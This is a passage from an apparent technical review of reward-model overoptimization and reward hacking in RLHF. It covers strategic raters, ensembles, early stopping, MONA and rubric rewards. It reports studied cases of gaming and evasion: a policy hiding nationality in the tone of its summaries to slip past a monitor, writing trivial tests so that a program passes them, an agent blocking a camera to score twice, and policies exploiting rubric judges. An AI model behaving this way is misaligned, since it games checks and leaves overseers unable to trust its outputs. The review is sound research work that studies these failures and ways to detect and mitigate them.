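Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank outputs in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B falsely rank A last, A drops to 6 points and B wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate, such as choosing any output that beats every other in head-to-head votes. The lie fails under that rule because A still beats both B and C by three votes to two.

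Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each output, with a wider range where raters disagree. The developer can then reward outputs by the low end of the range, which is a softer version of using the lowest score. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. Their best version, which used the bottom 1% of the predicted range, did so 13% of the time. It correctly predicted which harmless answers people found more helpful 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method worked because one group of raters had objected to harmful answers, so it can't detect an exploit that every rater likes.

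Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about pooled ratings. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, and that training questions resemble those in deployment. Under these assumptions, when the trained model chooses between two options, its average effect on each person is the same as if it copied the choice of a rater picked at random for each question. If raters' choices are also perfectly consistent, nobody gains by lying. In the worst case, though, choosing this way can lose almost all of the possible benefit, by imposing most people's weak preferences on a few who care strongly. This didn't happen in the four datasets they examined.

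The two results concern different uses of the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that reproduces the raters' split between two options, while Siththaranjan and colleagues study one that picks the highest-scoring of many. Stronger optimization moves a policy from the first behavior toward the second. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a false answer to a true one, and the base policy gives the two equally often. With the usual KL penalty, the trained policy gives the false answer 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time under the stronger optimization of β = 10.

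### Raters with an agenda

Some raters may deliberately misreport their preferences to steer the policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies *strategyproof* rules, under which no rater can gain by doing this. In one of its examples, put in everyday terms, one rater values only humor and another values only detail. Output A has half a unit of each, while output B has three quarters of a unit of humor and no detail. A gives the two raters more in total, so the process chooses it if both report honestly. But if the first rater pretends to dislike detail as much as they like humor, the process chooses B. The first rater then gains a quarter of a unit, and the second loses half a unit.

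Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can make one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. Raters can also manipulate a method that maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied rater. But with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one that no rater can gain by manipulating, can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total satisfaction. This follows from a classic theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or choose only between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can produce terrible results for the group.

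Their compromise estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic plausible estimates. The most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as each person rates more outputs. This guarantee assumes the policy can adjust every feature independently, such as adding detail without making the answer longer. It also requires data from each rater that covers the whole range of possible policies, so a large pool of people who each rate a few outputs wouldn't be enough.

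Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie, but it doesn't correct honest mistakes. If most raters sincerely give too much credit for quotations, the median weight on quotations will also be too high.

### Averaging reward models

Developers can also pool reward models instead of people. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, explain why this can reduce overoptimization. They consider n reward models drawn independently from the same source, such as repeated training runs, and a policy ideally optimized for their average score. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of a policy optimized for the source's average reward model, and the expected difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The result approaches what a perfect reward model would achieve if the models' errors cancel out on average, but any bias the models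 share remains in the average score, and the policy is optimized for it.

Under the usual KL penalty, strong optimization magnifies any remaining error exponentially. At β = 10, overrating an output by 0.5 points multiplies its relative odds by about 148. Averaging ten reward models cuts the error to 0.05 points and the factor to about 1.6 if only one of them makes this mistake, but changes neither if all ten do.

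The theorem guarantees less for any particular number of reward models, because its worst-case bound contains a constant that also grows exponentially with optimization pressure. For scores between −1 and 1, the constant can reach about 5 billion at β = 10, so the bound may be useless for an ensemble of practical size, even if averaging works well. Measuring how much a few models help requires experiments.

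Retraining a reward model on the same comparisons mainly narrows the prediction gap. To narrow the approval gap as well, developers would need reward models trained on comparisons from people with different weaknesses, including some who can check the evidence.

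## Tests of weaker optimization with simulated raters

Researchers have tested weaker optimization mostly on simulated raters, which let them measure quality at every step. As optimization increases, quality usually rises and then falls. Stopping early, combining several reward models and collecting fresh labels all reduce the decline. But most of these experiments define good as whatever the simulated rater approves of, so they test protection against errors in the reward model, not against the rater's own mistakes. In a 2026 robot study that combined human labels with a separate measure of success, most methods failed on one task.

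### The gold scorer

Gao and colleagues introduced the standard design, in which one model stands in for the human rater and a second learns from its labels. Their simulated rater, or gold scorer, was InstructGPT's reward model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs, optimized a policy against them and used the gold scorer to grade the results.

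The gold score followed a different curve for each method of optimization:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy. The base policy's score is set to zero. The constant α reflects how fast the gold score rises at first, and β reflects how strongly the reward model's errors lower it later.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 5 nats, after about 400 draws, it would take 20 nats and over a billion draws to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

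That many draws corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats, roughly where quality began to fall under reinforcement learning in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a 10-nat limit that works for one method is weak evidence about the right limit for the other.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so quality declined more slowly. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones did not help. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

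A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. It only made the policy settle earlier, so its effect on quality was much like that of stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend heavily on their training settings.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the design with a larger gold scorer and measured the effect of the number of comparisons. With the best n for each reward model, the highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as their theory predicted. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fit about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The theory also implies that ten times as many comparisons justify raising the KL budget by only about 2.3 nats.

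Overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs to human answers. Correcting for length, a common exploit, didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

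### Stopping at the peak

If quality peaks, a developer can try to find the peak and stop optimizing there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find the peak using a sample of outputs that have both a reward model score and a measurement of true quality.

The HedgeTune method ranks each output by its score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest. In best-of-n, the selected output has rank u with probability density n × u^(n−1), which shifts toward the top as n grows. The developer can therefore calculate the average quality for every n from the same sample and choose the n at which quality stops rising.

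Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem that average quality changes direction at most once as n grows, so the first peak is the only one. They state it for any bounded, non-negative measure of quality, which is too broad. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once as the reward model's score rises, for example if the reward model is reliable up to some score and misleading above it.

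Suppose instead that outputs are good only if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%. A single draw is good 40% of the time. The best of 3 is good 61% of the time, the best of 45 only 5%, and the best of 10,000 almost always. A developer who stopped increasing the number of draws at the first peak would avoid the decline but miss the later rise.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues made the reward model wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 outputs. They compared ordinary best-of-n with a softer, partly random version, whose randomness they tuned with their own method. From about 50 draws onward, the softer version achieved about 10% higher true quality. They also tested reward models trained on a gold scorer's labels. When a reward model disagreed with the gold scorer throughout, using the base policy without any selection worked best.

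The method needs measurements of true quality only once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a model judge or a reward model too expensive for routine use. To protect human raters, the measurements would have to come from people who can check what the usual raters can't. If the usual raters supplied them, the method would find the point where approval peaks, which may come long after quality has started to fall.

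### Penalizing unusual outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) keep the large number of draws but lower the scores of unusual answers, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the base policy. The network does this poorly for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error indicates how unusual an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and pick the answer with the highest result.

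The test used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and drew up to 512 answers per question. The table gives the highest accuracy across all numbers of draws, then the accuracy at 512 draws. In the last column, the method ignored the reward model's score and picked the least unusual answer.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
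| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty helped on all three benchmarks, even though Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K questions. But on the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score worked best, so part of the penalty's gain there seems to come from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty might help less with a good one.

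These results are based on whether each answer is correct, so they don't depend on a gold scorer's ratings. But a penalty on unusual outputs can't stop exploits that look ordinary, such as the invented quotation in the bridge example.

### Combining reward models

An ensemble of reward models can stand in for a panel of raters. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same labels from a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters. Each model started from different random values and received the data in a different order.

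The researchers compared three ways to combine the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalizes outputs on which the models disagree. With best-of-n and up to 12,500 draws, all three methods led to final quality as much as 30% higher than the average for a single reward model. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people, the advantage grew to as much as 75%. With the flipped labels, quality still peaked and then fell with the mean, but it did not fall with the two more cautious methods.

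In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a penalty 20 times as strong, which reduced quality considerably.

This is good evidence that ensembles narrow the prediction gap, but weaker evidence about pooling human raters, because all five models imitated the same rater. The labels were also flipped at random, so they didn't favor any particular kind of bad output.

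*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models worked better than a single reward model, especially when their members came from different pretraining runs rather than differing only in the final training on preferences. But all the members of an ensemble sometimes made similar errors, and the policy still exploited those.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this geometrically by splitting the ensemble members' errors into a part that moves their average and a part that cancels out. A search for the highest average score can exploit only the first part, which fully contains any errors that all members share.

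### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

As a policy changes, it produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from, which is why fresh labels help. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. If the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k.

The gain comes from starting each round at the beginning of a new curve, where quality rises fastest. Four rounds would add about 1.4 × β × d, assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

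*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labeling over four rounds. In each round, a gold scorer with 7 billion parameters compared outputs on 1,000 prompts. The gold score of the first round's policy fell below zero beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

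Training the reward model on labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's version often failed to recover once they had become overoptimized, even with a better reward model.

When a cap limits each round's selection, restarting also keeps each policy within one round's cap of the base policy, so increases in an exploit's frequency don't multiply across rounds. But the policy loses useful improvements from earlier rounds and has to relearn them.

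The fresh labels in this experiment came from a rater whose verdict was correct by definition. If a human rater kept making the same mistake, training the reward model on the labels from all rounds would reinforce that mistake.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Developers can also limit how far ahead a policy optimizes. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows, so a policy can learn to use an early action to set up an exploit later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later.

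The researchers tested MONA in three settings where they could measure the intended behavior separately from the reward. In the first, a Gemini model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A model judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the Gemini model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

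In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then used only the summary to decide on the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized references to nationality. Ordinary training taught the policy to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and the monitor detected almost none of this. For example, the policy described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably, but when the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it emphasized how little disposable income the teacher had. The MONA policy did not use nationality in its decisions.

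In the third, an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after the first box. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could score twice. The MONA agent pushed in only one box, as intended.

The protection depends on where the overseer's estimates come from. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The policy again learned to hide nationality in the tone. To prevent this, the overseer has to judge whether an action seems likely to help, without seeing how it turns out. This limits what the policy can learn, because the policy gets no reward for a good strategy the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, partly for this reason.

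MONA could help when raters judge long conversations, because it removes the reward for early replies that only prepare the rater to approve of later ones. But it doesn't prevent exploits within a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and the invented quotation is another. They also show formally that the policy still has an incentive to influence the overseer, for instance by making an action look more useful than it is.

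### Human labels and a known outcome

A gold scorer defines true quality, so no output can fool it as it might fool a person. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) avoids this limitation by training reward models on people's judgments of simulated robots, for which the simulator records the true result. At each step, the reward model scores 256 variations on a plan from a policy that imitates successful examples, and the planner carries out an average of them weighted toward the high-scoring ones. In a hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring plan.

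On two walking tasks with crowdworkers' labels, hard search did worse than gentle search. On a task in which a robot arm opens a drawer, one of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing which was better. When the researcher had a preference, it matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Yet hard search reduced the true score from 898 to 216, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, although the imitating policy had opened it every time without search.

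The cause seems to have been the 55 pairs that the person couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out the 55 difficult pairs and put the other 245 in their true order, hard search never opened the drawer. High accuracy on the clear pairs therefore didn't keep the planner from failing, because its search depended on the close ones.

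The next table compares remedies on the drawer task under hard search, except in the first and last rows. The simulated labels came from a formula with random errors. The cautious ensemble subtracts the standard deviation of five reward models' scores from their mean.

| Method | Score with 500 simulated labels | Score with 300 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating policy, no search | 898 | 898 |
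| Hard search, one reward model | 504 | 216 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 801 | 261 |
| Search strength calibrated against true results | 840 | 852 |

The ensemble recovered most of the loss with simulated labels but very little with human ones. Bakshi and Bose also found that disagreement among reward models trained on the same labels can understate their actual errors by a factor of up to 2.8, so a search can look safer than it is.

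Fresh labels helped more in the simulated case. When half of the 500 labels covered movements the planner had chosen, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, better than the imitating policy. The researchers didn't repeat this test with human labels.

The calibration in the last row begins by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. The more often the reward model matches this ranking, the harder the planner searches. When the true results determined the ranking, the reward model trained on human labels matched it too rarely to count as reliable, so the planner did not search at all. The drawer still opened in every run, but the planner gained nothing from its reward model.

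A real developer would need people to rank the pairs. When the person who had supplied the training labels ranked them, the method relied too heavily on the reward model, and the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher ranked them, the planner barely searched, and the drawer opened in all 10. Yet the two had agreed on all 73 training pairs on which both had expressed a preference, so checking their agreement wouldn't have revealed the problem.

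Correcting for the many pairs that the first person couldn't tell apart also restored success in all 10 runs. The experiment shows that calibration can fail when the evaluator shares the reward model's blind spots, but two people and one task are too few to show how often an independent evaluator would help.

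## Tests of training on rubrics scored by models

Unlike weaker optimization, a rubric replaces the question the rater answers with several specific ones. Researchers have mostly tested rubrics with model judges. Under the same training settings, judges with rubrics have produced better policies than judges without them. But some policies learned to meet the criteria while their answers got worse in ways the criteria didn't cover, and stronger judges only partly prevented this.

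### From criteria to a reward

OpenAI tried an early version of the idea in safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wrote rules for the policy's behavior, such as that refusals shouldn't be judgmental, and had a language model grade outputs against them. The trained policy scored 97.1 on F1, which here balances safety against usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The two methods differed in the rater as well as in the question the rater answered, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

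Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model writes 7 to 20 criteria, usually with a reference answer to work from, and labels each one by importance. A model judge then marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is

reward = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt without seeing the rubric, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

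Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The table uses these weights in an invented rubric for the bridge question. The false answer gives 1913 as the year the bridge opened, quotes the imaginary newspaper report of the ceremony and explains why the town wanted a bridge. The plain answer gives only the year, 1931.

| Criterion | Weight | False answer | Plain correct answer |
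|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 1931 as the opening year | 1.0 | Not met | Met |
| Supports the date with a source | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Explains why the town built the bridge | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Describes the opening ceremony | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses clear language | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **67%** | **43%** |

The false answer wins because four lesser criteria together outweigh the essential one. A developer could give the year more weight, but the plain answer would win only if that weight were above 1.7, and the threshold would be higher if the rubric had more criteria that the false answer met.

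A veto criterion instead sets the whole reward to zero when an answer fails it. With a veto on the year, the false answer scores zero and the plain one keeps its 43%. But an answer that gives the correct year, 1931, and still invents the quotation scores 100%, because the judge can't check the newspaper's archive.

Vetoes also make mistakes more harmful. If the rubric's writer wrongly believed the bridge opened in 1913, the veto would remove all reward from every correct answer. If a rubric had ten vetoes, and the judge wrongly failed a faultless answer on each of them 3% of the time, independently, about 26% of faultless answers would earn nothing.

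### Rubrics compared with a single score

Gunjal and colleagues' clearest comparison used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy several times on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on another 1,000. In the runs compared below, the judge gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10, and the runs differed only in what else the judge had to read.

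| What the judge read besides the prompt and the answer | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A rubric helped about as much as a reference answer, and using both helped most. Part of the benefit probably comes from having a stronger model than the judge write the rubric, since the criteria pass some of that model's knowledge to the judge.

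Gunjal and colleagues got the strongest results overall when the rubric guided a single overall rating. Adding up separate marks also improved on the base policy, but they describe fixed weights as potentially brittle.

HealthBench also favors rubrics somewhat, because it scores answers by rubric. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged answers both during training and on HealthBench, so a policy that had learned to exploit it would score higher than it should. A multiple-choice science exam avoids both problems. On that exam, training with rubrics beat training on ratings alone by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

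*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective criteria that each cover one aspect of quality, which makes them easier to check. It cites evidence that rewarding bad outputs often harms training more than failing to reward good ones. In its first experiments, some models responded to the checklists by writing a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer.

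### Exploiting the judge

Later studies tracked this kind of exploitation during training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and science rubrics, with one of two models as the judge, and checked the judge's scores against a panel of three leading models from different companies. GPT-4o-mini, the cheaper judge, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

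Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the policy had just begun to get credit for. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the cheaper judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Some of this share is ordinary marking error that the policy did not cause, so its growth is more informative than its level.

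The two policies' HealthBench scores diverged in the same way. The score of the policy trained with the cheaper judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other policy's score was still rising at the end of training.

The judges made three common mistakes, each about equally often. They passed a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the exact claim. The stronger judge made the same mix of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many. Training didn't change the mix much either.

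Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar pattern when they graded a policy with both its training judge and a stronger model. On difficult health questions, the score from the stronger model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's score fell 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the two judges would not explain why one's scores fell as the other's rose.

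A policy seems to find a weakness sooner when the weakness often goes along with good work. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a rubric score whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or praise for itself. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. This started around step 68 for blessings in health answers, where blessings were about as common in good early answers as in bad ones, and around step 460 for self-praise, which was more common in bad answers. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the pattern is worrying for exploits like the invented quotation, since real quotations usually accompany careful work.

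Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searched training logs for the start of exploitation without knowing which feature earned the bonus. The agent found the exploitation in all six runs, usually within about 20 steps of the reference date. Two simpler monitors that checked one step at a time each missed three of the six. So developers may be able to spot an exploit by comparing early and late answers, even if no single answer looks suspicious.

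### Exploiting the rubric

Better judges can't make up for what a rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the base policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

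The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion for recommending a visit to a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it might mislead. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this correlation doesn't prove that the rubrics' makeup caused the decline.

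*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested a different explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the marks for separate criteria. It measured coverage, which is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. It also measured appropriateness, which is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Ordinary rubric training raised a small model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

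The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

They then trained the model in other ways on the same prompts. The table gives averages over three runs, except for the untrained model.

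| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate marks | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of separate marks, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a veto | 36.8 | 35.0 |

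Grouping helps because the policy earns nothing for meeting an easy criterion unless it also meets the harder ones in the same group. Suppose a group has three criteria, and the policy meets each of the two easy ones 90% of the time and the third, making the correct decision, 20% of the time. If these chances are independent, the policy earns the group's credit 16% of the time. Always meeting both easy criteria would raise that to only 20%, while always making the correct decision would raise it to 81%.

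Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness well below the untrained model's level. Credit still added up across groups, so the model could gain by writing more. Training the model to copy example answers released with the rubrics did better on both measures, raising appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, although the model did worse on medical and science exams.

The harm from the sum varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue but rose by 16 in writing, where two model judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one of these judges preferred the untrained model about 1% of the time and the other about 90%. A model's overall verdict is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether rubric training has gone wrong, though in medicine both judges agreed with the physicians' criteria.

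### Vetoes and revised criteria

The vetoes in the last row of the table covered failures that no criterion had mentioned, such as delaying urgent care. They seem to have contributed little to the overall result, since removing them lowered appropriateness only from 36.8 to 34.5, which is within the variation between runs. In the test with edited answers, however, recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points with the vetoes and not at all under the ordinary sum.

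Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training, after a policy has found a loophole. At each step, a model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the policy has exploited a criterion, the model rewrites the criterion or adds a veto, and the reward becomes

reward = (share of criteria met) × (1 if the answer passes every veto, otherwise 0).

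If it finds no exploit, it looks for the most important difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into a more demanding criterion. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only a script, so the policy returned Python code. Comparing the answers revealed the loophole, and the new veto required a broadcast script.

Li and colleagues tested the veto separately, in a version that repaired loopholes but didn't otherwise sharpen the criteria. With vetoes, the policy scored 82.9 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following. When the new criteria only counted toward the average, it scored 80.8, because it could offset a violation by doing well on other criteria.

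With fixed rubrics, the policy's answers were best relative to GPT-4.1's around step 100 and then got worse. Adding two general criteria against exploitation delayed the decline until about step 220. With the full method, the policy was still improving at step 300, when a separate model judge preferred its answers to GPT-4.1's 47% of the time.

People agreed with 99% of the method's decisions about exploits when it had a reference answer, but only 67% when it didn't. Without references, it also scored 77.4 on InfoBench, below the 81.2 for a fixed rubric. Revising criteria therefore works well when someone can supply a good answer, but may do harm otherwise. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that a method that finds new criteria by comparing pairs of responses gained up to 8 percentage points over fixed human-written rubrics. When Li and colleagues tried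 that method on the same base model, it beat the fixed rubric on one test but scored below it on InfoBench.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) reduces what the model judge has to decide by giving priority to criteria that a program can check. For the other criteria, it shows the judge only the context it needs. This limits output bandwidth and makes the questions more specific.

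### Withholding criteria

A policy that never sees the rubric can still learn its criteria from the rewards and exploit them. Yang and colleagues therefore leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. They use the same remaining criteria for all the answers to a prompt, which keeps the comparison fair.

Leaving out about half the criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The table gives the stronger model's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

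| | Best score, full rubric | Best score, half withheld | Average for steps 400–600, full rubric | Average for steps 400–600, half withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science questions | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

Stopping training at the peak would have worked better than continuing with half the criteria. In science, it would have scored about 10 points higher, even with the full rubric. But finding the peak takes a more reliable judge, and the one in this study cost 20 times as much to run.

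Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests why the protection is limited. Withholding criteria at random shrinks every answer's average advantage by the same factor, but training cancels that factor when it then rescales the rewards for each prompt. Training therefore still rewards an exploit on average. Random withholding only makes the reward noisier, especially for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion.

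Similar criteria weaken the effect further. If three criteria all reward a tidy layout and each independently has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Withholding similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and this version did better in both subjects. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a policy's answers differed most produced worse scores late in training than the ordinary rubric.

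A developer can also keep some criteria out of training and use them only for checking, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did with the physicians' criteria. These criteria reveal a decline that the training score does not show. They lose their value if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose between policies, because this can select policies that exploit them too.

### Where the exploits go

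Rubrics protect against some exploits that work by improving a judge's overall impression. A strict judge gives no credit for a confident tone unless a criterion mentions it. But the medical results suggest that, under strong optimization, much of the exploitation shifts to whatever the criteria don't measure. The policy covers every topic on the list, rather than trying to sound right, and makes the decision that matters hard to find.

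Two studies compare rubrics with overall scoring at roughly equal optimization pressure. Gunjal and colleagues show that an overall rating improves when the judge has read a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that, in medicine, one score for the whole list works better than adding up separate marks for the same criteria. In science, however, neither a single score nor simple grouping recovered much of the lost appropriateness, and rewriting the groups helped more. Both studies fixed the training settings rather than the distance from the base policy, so one reward may have moved the policy further than another. Together, they support using criteria to inform a judgment rather than letting points for minor criteria make up for a serious failure.

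### What carries over to people

The reward is calculated the same way whether people or models mark the criteria. If people marked the bridge rubric perfectly, the false answer would lose the 0.7 points for its source but still get 43%, the same as the plain correct answer. But we can infer little about people's error rates from those of the model judges, because people's depend on their time, their knowledge and what they can look up.

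In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, which a copy of the original model graded using rubrics drawn from published papers. After training, 25 machine learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the original and trained models' plans for 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time.

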